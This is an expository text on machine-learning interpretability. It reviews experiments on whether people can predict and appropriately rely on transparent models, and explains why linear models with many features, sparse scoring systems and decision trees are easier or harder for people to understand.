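Anyone who copied the two-feature model's price for the ten typical apartments would have been wrong by about $178,000 on average, against $232,000 or more for participants who saw the model's price and then adjusted it. Participants did not stay significantly closer to the simple two-feature model, whose workings they could see, than to an eight-feature model whose workings were hidden, although the researchers had expected them to. Average deviations from the models' prices were $155,000 and $151,000, respectively (*t*(994) = 0.67, *p* = 0.5). The researchers had planned the sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so they could have missed a small effect, but probably not one large enough to matter much to a buyer.

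Participants who saw the two weights said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this confidence. The difference in confidence was no longer significant in the second experiment.

Deviation is a crude measure of influence, because a person's estimate may be close to the model's price by coincidence. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before seeing the model, and were then asked to revise their estimates. The researchers could then calculate the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the difference between their first estimate and the model's price. If someone first estimates $1 million, sees the model's price of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5.

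The average weight was 0.64 for the visible two-feature model and 0.60 for the closed box with eight features, and the difference was again not significant (*t*(819) = 1.27, *p* = 0.205). A fifth group saw the closed box labelled "Human Expert" and followed it about as closely, with an average weight of 0.61.

Comparing both models with visible weights to both black-box models gives small effects in opposite directions. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights made predictions that differed slightly more from the model's (*p* = 0.016). In the third experiment, they followed its advice slightly more (*p* = 0.001). Neither result is a strong basis for a general claim about transparency and trust.

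### The apartment with three bathrooms

The last two apartments in the test were there to see whether people would notice a bad prediction. Since the model adds $350,000 per bathroom whatever the size of the home, the researchers could make it fail by adding bathrooms. They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and only 726 square feet. The two-feature version prices it at

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000,

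and the eight-feature version at $1,475,960, so everyone saw $1.5 million. No such apartment existed, so there was no true price to compare with. But more than a million dollars of that figure comes from the bathrooms, and the researchers were confident that it was far too high.

The researchers counted people as detecting and correcting the model's mistake if their own estimates moved well away from the model's. People could do this without knowing why the model was wrong. The formal hypothesis did not specify a direction, but the researchers suspected that people who could see the weights would do better.

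Instead, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not see them (*F*(1, 994) = 8.81, *p* = 0.003). Those who saw the two-feature model's weights, and who had predicted the model's output best, estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model. The other three groups averaged between $1.25 million and $1.38 million. The second experiment produced the same pattern with apartment prices a tenth as high.

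The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two versions of the model predicted $1,190,000 and about $1,100,000, so participants would have been better off without a model. In both experiments, participants who saw the model's weights also ended up further from the true price than those who didn't. However, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved away from the model's price, so the evidence from this apartment is less consistent.

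In the third experiment the effect disappeared. People who saw the weights corrected both overestimates about as well as people who did not.

### Why visible weights might hide a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered two reasons why the third experiment came out differently. One is information overload, by which they mean that a screen full of numbers draws visual attention away from the apartment, so people fail to notice the three bathrooms. They don't mean the strain of holding many numbers in memory. In the third experiment, participants studied each apartment before the model appeared, so they had a better chance of noticing the bathrooms.

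The other is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they can already see. In the first two experiments, participants made their final estimate with their guess at the model's price still on the screen. Those who had predicted the model well would have seen a figure near $1.5 million. People with closed boxes seem to have assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their guesses were lower and pulled their final estimates down. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the participant's own first estimate, which did not depend on the model.

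The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. Half the participants saw a warning above the odd apartments that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual, and were asked to take this into account. The experiment also added a second invented apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model priced at $1.14 million.

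| Average estimate | Weights visible | Closed box |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| 726 square feet, warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, the estimates of people who saw the weights were again closer to the model's inflated prices (*p* < 0.001 for both apartments). With the warning, estimates fell in both groups and the remaining differences were not significant. The researchers take this as support for information overload, since the warning draws attention to what people had missed on the crowded screen.

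The experiment is good evidence that people had overlooked the layout, but weaker evidence that too much information was the reason. The visible model in this experiment had only two weights and a constant, which is not much to read. If the amount of information were the main problem, the eight-feature display should have done the most harm in the earlier experiments, yet the two-feature group came closest to the inflated price. Anchoring on a good guess could explain that, but the effect persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody made such a guess. Alternatively, people who can follow a calculation may become more willing to accept its result, and so check the apartment less carefully. The warning would help in that case too, because it told people to allow for the layout.

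The researchers suggest warning users when a case is unusual, which the fourth experiment supports. They also suggest asking users for their own estimate before showing them the model's. This fits the results of the third experiment, but none of the four experiments tested it separately. None tested their last suggestion, which is to hide the weights until someone asks for them.

The weights that hindered participants had helped the researchers, who designed the three-bathroom apartment after reading the model and seeing that it would give extra bathrooms an absurd value. People also discovered the asthma problem in the pneumonia project by reading the rules. In both cases, they were looking for faults and had time to think about what each part of the model implied. The participants were pricing one apartment after another, and had to notice that a weight suited to most homes was wrong for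 this one.

### Interpretability known by its effects

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues regard interpretability as a latent property that nobody can set or measure directly, much as psychologists can measure intelligence only through performance on tasks. They argue that what counts as interpretable "must be defined by people's behavior" and not by what seems intuitive to the model's designer. Designers can change the number of features, the visibility of the weights or the layout of the screen. Researchers can then measure how well people predict the model, how far they follow it when it is right, and whether they catch it when it is wrong.

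The latent view agrees with the predictive definition that people are the judges of interpretability, and that a model is not interpretable just because it is linear. But it treats prediction as only one of several signs, and in the apartment experiments the signs did not agree. The visible two-feature model was the easiest to predict, but it was no better than the black boxes at persuading people and the worst at getting them to correct a gross error. On the latent view, there may be no single answer to whether it was the most interpretable version. It clearly was by the predictive definition, at least for typical apartments, but this did not make it a better aid.

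If the effects attributed to interpretability keep diverging, it becomes doubtful that a single latent property produces them. It may then be clearer to report each effect under its own name.

### How far the results reach

The participants were laypeople doing one short task with one kind of model. An estate agent might have noticed the three bathrooms immediately, and a statistician might have worked through all eight terms. Participants received a flat fee, $2.50 in the first two experiments, so they earned nothing extra for careful arithmetic. Their large errors with eight visible weights therefore show what people do with such a display under ordinary motivation, which is often what matters in practice.

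The researchers selected apartments for which both versions predicted the same price after rounding. This makes the comparison fair but also unusual, because the six extra features hardly affected the predictions. In many real models the extra features do change the outputs, and a person who ignores them will mispredict the model. Eight features is also very few compared with the thousands in a typical text classifier, whose weights most people could not work through.

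Participants who saw the two-feature model knew six things about each apartment that the model didn't use. Some may have distrusted it for that reason, since nobody told them the other features would add almost nothing to its accuracy. Some who saw the eight-feature model may have distrusted it because it gave the number of rooms a negative weight. Either reaction would affect how closely people followed the model, regardless of how well they could predict it.

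The second experiment was a close replication by the same team, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who have published their data and code. Other teams have since studied whether people rely more on a model whose workings they can see. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) studied algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use a model's predictions even when they are better than one's own. They based their design on a 2018 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey rather than on the apartment study, and they did not ask anyone to predict the model's output.

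Their 280 participants estimated how many bicycles people would rent in a given hour, from the weather, the time and the type of day, and could earn up to £5 for accuracy. The model was additive, like the pneumonia model, but much smaller, with six features. About half the participants saw its curves before starting. Some had to decide once, before making 20 estimates, whether to rely on the model. Among these, 63.9% of those who had seen the curves chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that was not significant (*p* = 0.724).

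Control did affect whether participants chose to use the model. When they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose to use it, compared with 51.1% when they had to accept its predictions unchanged (*p* = 0.003).

The finding on transparency fits the apartment experiments but is much less precise. Only 180 people faced the choice, so the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 11 percentage points to a rise of about 18. People who saw the curves also made slightly smaller errors, averaging 108.8 bicycles against 115.9, but the difference could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that confirming an effect of that size would take 1,289 participants. They note that participants saw the curves once, in advance, and may not have studied them. In the apartment experiments, the weights stayed on the screen.

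Professionals may react differently from laypeople. The apartment study found little difference in how closely laypeople followed interpretable and uninterpretable models. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) describes a field study at a large multinational fashion company. According to MIT Sloan, where Kellogg teaches, the company's decision makers accepted advice more often from a model they could not interpret, which was harder to question, than from one they could.

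## Linear models with thousands of features: a text classifier

The apartment model had at most eight features, and people who could see all eight weights predicted it badly. A linear text classifier usually has thousands, one for each word in its vocabulary. It still only adds up weighted features, so any extra difficulty in predicting it must come from the number of features and what they stand for.

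### Why small linear models are easy to grasp

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines why researchers call linear models interpretable. He finds four properties that help a person grasp how a trained model's outputs depend on its inputs. First, a linear model has a simple shape, which is a straight line for one feature and a plane for two. Second, each weight has a plain meaning, which is how strongly its feature counts. Third, the features' contributions add up, so a person can work out each one separately. Fourth, the same change in a feature always changes the output by the same amount, which is true only of linear models.

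This constant response is especially useful for prediction, as the lender's model in the first section showed. Someone who can see the totals could recover every weight and the constant term of a linear model with *n* features from *n* + 1 well-chosen inputs. The lender's model has three features, so four applicants would be enough.

### What a large number of features takes away

Räz thinks that models of every kind become less interpretable as the number of input features grows, and he accepts that beyond some point a person may not be able to understand them at all. Nobody can plot a model with 200 features in full, but he doubts that this alone makes it uninterpretable. The calculations also get longer, and it becomes harder to understand overall how the inputs affect the output.

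*Text Categorization with Support Vector Machines* (Joachims, 1998) describes a common way to turn texts into features, called a bag of words. Each distinct word is a feature, its value is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and the model ignores word order. Joachims got 9,962 features from 9,603 Reuters news stories, even after leaving out very common words such as "and" and words that occurred fewer than three times.

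A text contains only a small part of this vocabulary, and the words it lacks add nothing to the sum. But if it contains 200 different words from the vocabulary, a person still has to look up and add 200 weights, which takes about 17 minutes at five seconds each. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time will complete eight steps without a mistake 92% of the time, but 200 steps only 13% of the time.

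Most readers would look at the few largest weights instead. Suppose that each of the 200 words occurs once, and that the model outputs "positive" if the weights add up to more than zero. The five largest weights sum to +1.5. The other 195 are each 0.1 in size, and each is as likely to be negative as positive. The small weights partly cancel out, but their sum still has a standard deviation of

0.1 × √195 ≈ 1.4.

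The classifier labels the text negative if this sum falls below −1.5, which happens about 14% of the time. A reader who looks only at the top five words will therefore predict the wrong output for about one such text in seven, although every ignored weight is tiny. This reader will be wrong more often on longer texts.

| Small weights ignored | Standard deviation of their sum | Chance of predicting the wrong output |
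|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.45 | under 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 2% |
| 195 | 1.40 | 14% |
| 500 | 2.24 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 32% |

Words on the same subject tend to occur together, so the small weights in a real text may not have random signs and may be more often negative than positive, or the reverse. If each of the 195 small weights has a 55% chance of being negative, the reader is wrong 63% of the time, compared with less than 1% if each has a 55% chance of being positive. The reader cannot tell from the top five words which case applies.

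How easy a model is to predict depends on the sizes of its weights as well as their number. If the 195 small weights were 0.01 each, their sum would have a standard deviation of 0.14, and the top five alone would almost always give the right output.

Shortcuts may still work better than estimating the whole sum. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a computer model of human reasoning to compare strategies for predicting outputs from weights. On wine-quality data, its simulated users were right 73.3% of the time when they relied on the attributions of individual features, and 48.1% when they calculated approximately. On mushroom data, they mostly chose to calculate.

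Some counterfactual questions are easy to answer however long the text is. Deleting a word with a weight of 0.4 lowers the total by 0.4, whatever the other words are. But the reader needs to know the total to tell whether the deletion will change the predicted class.

### Weights that change sign

A weight can be misleading even about the effect of its own feature, like the weight for flu vaccination in Lipton's example. The invented figures below show how the sign of that weight can depend on the other features in the model. Vaccination lowers the risk by 4 percentage points in both age groups, but old people are at higher risk and are more often vaccinated.

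| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old people | 12% of 800 catch flu | 16% of 200 catch flu |
| Young people | 2% of 100 catch flu | 6% of 900 catch flu |
| Everyone | 10.9% of 900 catch flu | 7.8% of 1,100 catch flu |

A linear model whose only feature is vaccination gives it a weight of +3.1 percentage points, because vaccinated people tend to be older. If the model also includes age, the weight becomes −4 percentage points.

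Räz accepts that this dependence on the choice of features is a real problem, but he considers it a problem for using a model to understand the world, not for understanding the model itself. His distinction is reasonable for a person who does the whole sum, since the weights still give the model's output. It is less reassuring for someone who reads only a few weights, because correlated features can have large weights that nearly cancel.

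Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, analyse how this happens. Take two features with correlation *r*, whose correlations with the true answer are *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>, and scale all three variables to a standard deviation of 1. The weights that fit the data best are

*w*<sub>1</sub> = (*R*<sub>1</sub> − *rR*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *r*²) and *w*<sub>2</sub> = (*R*<sub>2</sub> − *rR*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *r*²).

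When the features are nearly identical, 1 − *r*² is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies any small difference between *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub>. If *r* is 0.98 and both features have a correlation of 0.60 with the answer, both weights are 0.30. If *R*<sub>2</sub> is 0.55 instead, the weights are 1.54 and −0.96. The two weights add up to about 0.6 either way, so the model's output hardly changes when both features are high. A person who read only the weight of 1.54 would expect a much larger output.

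The same thing happens in real data. Sharma and colleagues used 81 features of a material's chemical composition to predict the temperature below which it becomes superconducting. When they trained the model on samples of 810 materials, many weights varied from sample to sample by as much as their average size. With samples of 16,200 materials, the weights were much steadier, and the model explained 73.5% of the variation in the test data. But the mean and geometric mean of the atomic masses, which carry nearly the same information, had weights of opposite sign.

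One treatment, ridge regression, penalises large weights during training. It made the weights steadier, and the predictions stayed good. But Sharma and colleagues warn that changing the strength of the penalty can change the pattern of weights while hardly affecting accuracy, so accuracy can't show which pattern to believe. They conclude that researchers should select fewer features. *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) similarly recommends a limited set of variables, each with a clear physical meaning.

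A feature may also need a large weight even though it doesn't help predict the answer by itself. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes such features, called suppressors, which a model uses to subtract noise from another feature. For example, a model can calculate a person's body weight by subtracting the weight of their clothes from their weight with clothes on. If the weight of the clothes is unrelated to body weight, someone trying to predict the model's output might ignore it as irrelevant, and would then be wrong every time.

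### Features that have lost their plain meaning

So far each feature has been something a reader can recognise, such as a word or an age. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* notes that linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of neural networks, which can work from raw or lightly processed data. A linear model built on such features may be short enough to simulate, but it is not decomposable, because its inputs mean little to the reader. The paper finds that a neural network can have an advantage over a linear model in this respect.

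Even a bag of words usually involves some engineering. Joachims multiplied the word counts by factors that favour rare words, then rescaled each text's list of values to a geometric length of 1 so that long and short texts would be comparable. For example, if a text has two words with values 3 and 4, its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the rescaled values are 0.6 and 0.8. If the weights for these words are 1 and −0.5, the total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

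Adding a third word with a value of 12 and a weight of zero raises the length to 13, shrinks the first two values to 0.23 and 0.31, and lowers the total to about 0.08, so a word with no weight cuts the total by more than half. A given change in a rescaled feature still has the same effect on the total everywhere, but this isn't true of the words on the page, which are what the reader sees and can change.

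### Predicting a classifier of hotel reviews

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could learn to predict the outputs of a linear bag-of-words model. The model, a logistic regression, classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 87.8% accuracy. People are only about 60% accurate on this task, so the participants were unlikely to have strong views about the reviews that would interfere with predicting the model.

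Participants worked through 20 training reviews and ten test reviews in a 90-minute session, with a test review after every two training reviews to help them remember what they had learned. For each review, they first guessed the model's output. They then saw the output and the model's confidence in it, and had up to three minutes to lower that confidence by editing the review without changing its account of the stay. The output and confidence updated as they edited. On training reviews, one group also saw the words highlighted according to their weights, and a control group did not. Neither group saw highlights on test reviews.

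Each group had about 25 people, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants received $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each output they reversed. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so a typical participant saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

Despite this practice, the group that saw the weights guessed the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the control group. Random guessing would give about 50%. After allowing for differences between the sets of reviews, Arora and colleagues estimated that the weights improved guesses by 2.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.1 to 6.7.

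Even the small margin over chance need not come from knowledge of the model. The model classifies 87.8% of reviews correctly. By the baseline formula given earlier, a person who ignores the model and classifies 60% correctly will match it 57.6% of the time if their errors are independent, which is more often than either group did.

However, the highlights appeared only after each guess, so nobody could consult the weights while guessing. The result shows how little people retained from seeing weights in a few dozen reviews, but not how well they could predict the model with a full list of weights in front of them.

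The weights were more useful for editing. During training, participants who saw them reversed the output for 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. In the test, which had no highlights, the figures were almost equal, at 16.0% and 15.0%. The group that had seen the weights lowered the model's confidence by 8.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 in the control group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant at the 5% level, but their interval for it, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero, so the evidence is borderline.

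They obtained a clearer result with BERT, a neural network that processes language. They trained a linear surrogate to imitate BERT, then showed participants the surrogate's highlights and its 20 strongest words for each output. In the test, these participants reversed 31.6% of BERT's outputs, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. But they were no better at guessing the outputs: they got 55.7% right, and the people without explanations got 57.1%.

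We would expect this from the 200-word example. A person who remembers a few strong words can use them to push the total in the desired direction, but to predict the output they also have to account for all the other words. Arora and colleagues similarly suggest that people may learn some of a model's associations without understanding how they combine.

### Making the model sparse

The main remedy is to give most features a weight of zero. A person can then ignore them, so a model that accepts 10,000 features may be easy to follow if only six have non-zero weights. Räz accounts for this by listing model size and number of inputs as separate factors that affect interpretability.

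The usual method is the lasso, which chooses the weights that minimise

prediction error + *λ* × (|*w*<sub>1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*w*<sub>n</sub>|).

A larger *λ* penalises weights more heavily. When features are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, and any weight smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. If the amount were 0.1 in the 200-word example, all 195 small weights would become zero. If the five large weights had been 0.3 each, they would shrink to 0.2, and their sum would fall from 1.5 to 1.0.

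A reader could then predict the new model's output perfectly from five words, but the new model disagrees with the old one on about one such text in seven. It may well be more accurate if the small weights were mostly noise, but it will be less accurate if they carried real information. Another drawback is that the large weights shrink too. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, a very sparse model requires a very large *λ*, which distorts the remaining weights.

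Doctors often use scoring systems, which are sparse linear models with small whole numbers as weights. Rounding an ordinary model's weights to whole numbers can lose important information. The survey gives the example of a model with weights of 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30 and many smaller ones, which round to 5, 6 and a row of zeros, although the lost weights may matter a great deal together. Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems*, therefore had a computer search directly for whole-number weights that give an accurate and sparse model. They used the method with the sleep laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital to screen patients for sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. The survey reproduces a scoring system of this kind, in which a patient with a score above 1 screens positive.

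| Patient's characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 4 |
| Hypertension | 4 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more | 2 |
| Body mass index of 40 or more | 2 more |
| Female | −6 |

A woman of 65 with hypertension and a body mass index of 32 scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 6 = 4 and screens positive. Without hypertension she would score 0 and screen negative. We can also describe the whole model in words, which nobody could do as completely for a model with 10,000 word weights. A man screens positive if he is 60 or over, has hypertension or has a body mass index of at least 30. A woman screens positive if she meets at least two of three conditions: being 60 or over, having hypertension, and having a body mass index of at least 40.

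Constraints can also prevent weights whose signs look wrong. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Interpretable Classification* (2013) lets experts require a weight to be positive or negative. This makes the model easier to believe but does not supply missing information. In the flu example without age, forbidding a positive weight for vaccination would only set that weight to zero.

Some evidence suggests that sparsity helps people predict a model's outputs, especially when they are in a hurry. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found in user studies that people under time pressure predicted outputs best with sparse explanations. Without time pressure, they did equally well with sparse explanations and with ones designed to be as faithful as possible to the model.

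### When sparsity fails

Sparsity works badly when the useful information is spread thinly over many features, as it often is in text. Joachims ranked the 9,962 words in the Reuters stories by how much information each gave about whether a story belonged to a particular category. He then trained a simple classifier on only the words ranked from 4,001 to 9,962, and it still did much better than chance. He concluded that a good text classifier should combine many words, and that discarding most of them may lose information.

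The same can happen with economic data. In *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017) analysed six well-known datasets, on subjects such as economic growth, share returns and court rulings, using a method that could favour either a few predictors or many. The method clearly favoured a very sparse model for only one dataset, on the fall in crime across American states. They also simulated data in which all 100 predictors mattered. The lasso set many weights to zero because each was small, although together those predictors were informative.

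By contrast, the lasso did not significantly reduce accuracy on the tabular data in the benchmark described earlier. How much sparsity reduces accuracy therefore depends on the data, and researchers need to measure it each time. Finding the best scoring system also takes a lot of computing. According to the survey, the leading methods in 2021 could handle at most thousands of examples and tens of features within an hour, far fewer features than a text classifier's vocabulary contains.

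Even an accurate sparse model can mislead people about the features it leaves out. Giannone and colleagues found much stronger evidence in their data about how many predictors to include than about which ones. When two features are nearly interchangeable, a small change in the training data may decide which of them the lasso keeps. A reader can ignore the dropped feature when predicting that model's output, but the feature may still be related to the outcome.

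## Decision trees: short paths through a structure too large to survey

To predict a decision tree's output for a single case, a person only has to follow the questions on one path, so they can ignore even more of the model than they could with a sparse linear model. However, the whole tree may contain far more questions than anyone can survey.

### How a tree grows and how to read it

Most training programs grow trees greedily. They choose the question that best separates the training data, split the data by the answers, and repeat this in each part. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to score a question, including Gini impurity, one of the most common. If there are two classes and *m* of a group's *n* examples belong to one of them, the group's impurity is 2*m*(*n* − *m*)/*n*, which is zero when every example belongs to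 the same class.

Suppose a bank has records of 100 loans, 40 of them unpaid. The impurity is 2 × 40 × 60/100 = 48. The program compares two possible first questions.

| First question | Yes | No | Impurity after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any missed payments in the past year? | 25 unpaid, 5 repaid | 15 unpaid, 55 repaid | 31.9 |
| Savings below one month's salary? | 30 unpaid, 20 repaid | 10 unpaid, 40 repaid | 40.0 |

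The learning algorithm chooses the question about missed payments, then looks for the next question within each group. Among the 70 borrowers with no missed payments, 11 of the 15 who borrowed more than a year's salary failed to repay, compared with 4 of the other 55. The algorithm therefore splits that group by loan size. If it stops there, the tree has three leaves, and each stores the most common outcome in its group. When the output is a number, each leaf stores its group's average instead.

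An applicant with no missed payments who wants to borrow half a year's salary gets two "no" answers and reaches the leaf "will repay". Following this path takes no arithmetic. Some counterfactual questions are just as easy. The path includes no question about the applicant's savings, so changing them can't change the output. If the applicant had missed a payment, the person inspecting the tree would go back to that question and follow the other branch.

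### Path length and the number of leaves

The depth of a tree is the number of questions on its longest path. Each extra level can double the number of leaves, so a tree of depth *d* has up to 2<sup>d</sup> leaves and 2<sup>d</sup> − 1 questions. That is 16 leaves and 15 questions at depth 4, and 1,048,576 leaves at depth 20, which would fill about 21,000 pages if listed 50 to a page. But someone who can find the right branches in the depth-20 tree has to answer at most 20 questions to predict any one case, which takes less than two minutes at five seconds each.

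A tree can also be deep without being large. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, trained trees on many public datasets. Their tree for the letter dataset had a depth of 6 and 64 leaves, the most possible at that depth. Their tree for the splice dataset had a depth of 88 but only 89 leaves, the fewest possible, because it was a single chain in which each answer either ended the path or led to the next question. The second tree is not much larger than the first, but a prediction from it can take 88 answers, compared with at most six from the first.

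The number of leaves matters more for questions about the whole model. To find out whether a lender's tree ever refuses people because of their age, someone has to check every split on age and compare the leaves below it, not just follow a few applicants' paths.

### Why people grasp trees differently from linear models

Räz explains the difference by how much a person can infer from one part of a model. A person can come to understand a whole linear model from its behaviour at one point, which Räz calls bottom-up. A tree divides the possible inputs into regions and gives one answer in each, so a person can't infer its behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. They have to understand it from the top down, starting with how the questions divide the inputs and then looking at the answers.

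This is why a few well-chosen inputs are enough to recover a linear model's weights but not a tree. Somebody who sees only a tree's outputs needs at least one from every leaf, and more to find the boundaries between regions. Somebody who has the tree's diagram doesn't need these samples, because the answers along the path to each leaf give a simple description of its region. These descriptions work even when there are too many features to plot. A small tree can be easy to grasp even when thousands of features are available, since people can ignore any that it doesn't use.

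Räz limits this claim to small trees. A tree that keeps growing can fit any finite set of training data perfectly, but it becomes too large for people to grasp. He therefore treats interpretability as a matter of degree, decreasing as the tree grows, so he does not have to say exactly how small a tree must be. Only models that always give the same output, such as the one that never predicts a pump breakdown, are both linear models and decision trees.

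### The odd-or-even problem

Some simple rules need enormous trees. Suppose *k* switches control a hallway light, which is on when an odd number of them are up. Mathematicians call this rule parity.

Every path in a correct tree must test all k switches, because any untested switch would still change the answer. Each leaf therefore covers exactly one combination of positions, so the tree needs 2<sup>k</sup> leaves.

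| Switches | Questions on each path | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

A person who knows the rule can predict the light by counting the raised switches, and knows that moving any one switch will change the light. Someone with only the tree for 20 switches can still predict the light correctly by following 20 branches, but to learn the rule they would have to notice the pattern among a million leaves.

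The size of the tree therefore depends on the form of the model as well as the difficulty of the problem. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) observes that a tree trained on parity contains exponentially many identical subtrees. After any number of switches, the remaining questions and answers depend only on whether the count so far is odd or even, so only two different subtrees can follow. A diagram that merged identical subtrees would need just 39 questions for 20 switches, one about the first switch and two about each of the others.

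Allowing different questions makes the model even smaller. *Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees* (2021) defines trees in which a single question can be about the parity of several features. The tree for the hallway light then needs only one question and two leaves, though the person must count to answer it.

The usual way of growing trees also fails on parity. If all four combinations of two switch positions are equally common, the light is on half the time whichever way the first switch points, so asking about that switch alone seems useless. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) shows that when the data also contain many irrelevant features, a greedy program that scores features by their correlation with the output may build an exponentially large tree before it does better than chance, even though the best tree has only four leaves. *Harnessing the Power of Choices in Decision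 Tree Learning* (2023) proves that trying more candidate questions at each step can raise accuracy from near chance to near perfect on some problems based on parity.

### Diagonal boundaries and repeated subtrees

Ordinary decision trees compare one feature at a time with a threshold. With two features, this makes every region a rectangle, so a tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase.

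Suppose a lender approves applicants whose savings exceed their debts. A linear model needs only the weights 1 and −1, and approves when the weighted sum is above zero. A tree could divide savings into *n* equal ranges and compare each applicant's debts with the midpoint of their savings range. If savings and debts are independent and spread evenly between zero and £100,000, the tree misclassifies applicants who fall in two triangles per range on a plot of debts against savings. Each triangle contains 1/(8*n*²) of all applicants, so the total error is 2*n* × 1/(8*n*²) = 1/(4*n*).

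| Savings ranges | Leaves | Questions on each path | Applicants misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 6.25% |
| 32 | 64 | 6 | 0.8% |
| 512 | 1,024 | 10 | 0.05% |

The paths stay short because each question about savings can halve the remaining ranges. But nowhere in a tree with 1,024 leaves can a reader see that the lender is comparing savings with debts. Van der Linden and colleagues mention oblique trees, whose questions can be about a weighted sum of features. One such question would reproduce the lender's rule exactly. However, each question is then a small linear model, and a person has to do arithmetic to answer it.

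Trees also grow when different branches need the same questions. For example, a burglar alarm might sound when both sensors at the same door detect movement. A tree for two doors may start with the front door. If the first front sensor is quiet, the next questions are about the back door. If the first front sensor detects movement but the second doesn't, another branch has to repeat the questions about the back door. Izza and colleagues obtained this seven-leaf tree, in abstract form, by training on all 16 possible inputs. With ten doors, a tree that deals with one door at a time has 2,047 leaves, although a person can state the rule in a sentence and check it door by door.

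### Conditions that a prediction does not need

One path in the alarm tree has four conditions: the first front sensor detects movement, the second doesn't, and both back sensors do. The alarm sounds, but the two conditions about the front door are unnecessary because movement at both back sensors would set it off anyway. A path has redundant conditions if some of them can be removed and the rest still guarantee the output.

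Removing questions from the tree may not solve this, because a question that is redundant on one path may be essential on another. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that redundancy is unavoidable for some problems. Suppose a fire alarm sounds when any of ten detectors senses smoke. Whatever order a correct tree checks them in, it has a path on which the first nine sense nothing and the tenth senses smoke. That path has ten conditions, although the last alone is enough to set off the alarm.

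Izza and colleagues found the same problem in trees trained on public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths had redundant conditions in trees built by the program Interpretable AI with a maximum depth of 6, and 46.9% did in trees built by an older program, ITI. In one deep tree, a path of 40 questions reduced to conditions on only five or six features. Finding the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for Interpretable AI and 0.29 seconds for ITI.

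They conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if interpretability means giving short explanations. The conclusion is weaker under the predictive definition, because someone who follows a path with redundant conditions still gets the right output, even though it takes longer than necessary.

Redundant conditions are more misleading when people see only one path through the tree. Izza and colleagues trained a small tree to decide whether to play tennis based on the weather, and one of its paths leads to "play" if humidity is high and the sky is overcast. The tree answers "play" on every overcast day, but a person who sees only this path might expect lower humidity to change the answer. Removing the humidity condition prevents this mistake.

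A shortened explanation can't always replace the tree, however. Its conditions guarantee one output, but it may not show what happens when they fail. There may also be several ways to shorten the same path. Izza and colleagues found 39 for one path of ten conditions, and a person who saw only one could miss other combinations of conditions that guarantee the same output.

### A small change in the data can change the whole tree

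Räz notes that trees can be sensitive to small changes in the training data. In the bank's case, suppose the question about savings had left an impurity of 32.0 instead of 40.0, just above the 31.9 for missed payments. The bank then discovers that one borrower who failed to repay was wrongly recorded as having missed a payment in the past year. Correcting that record raises the impurity for missed payments to 33.1, so savings becomes the first question instead. Every later question then depends on different groups of borrowers, and the new tree may look quite unlike the old one.

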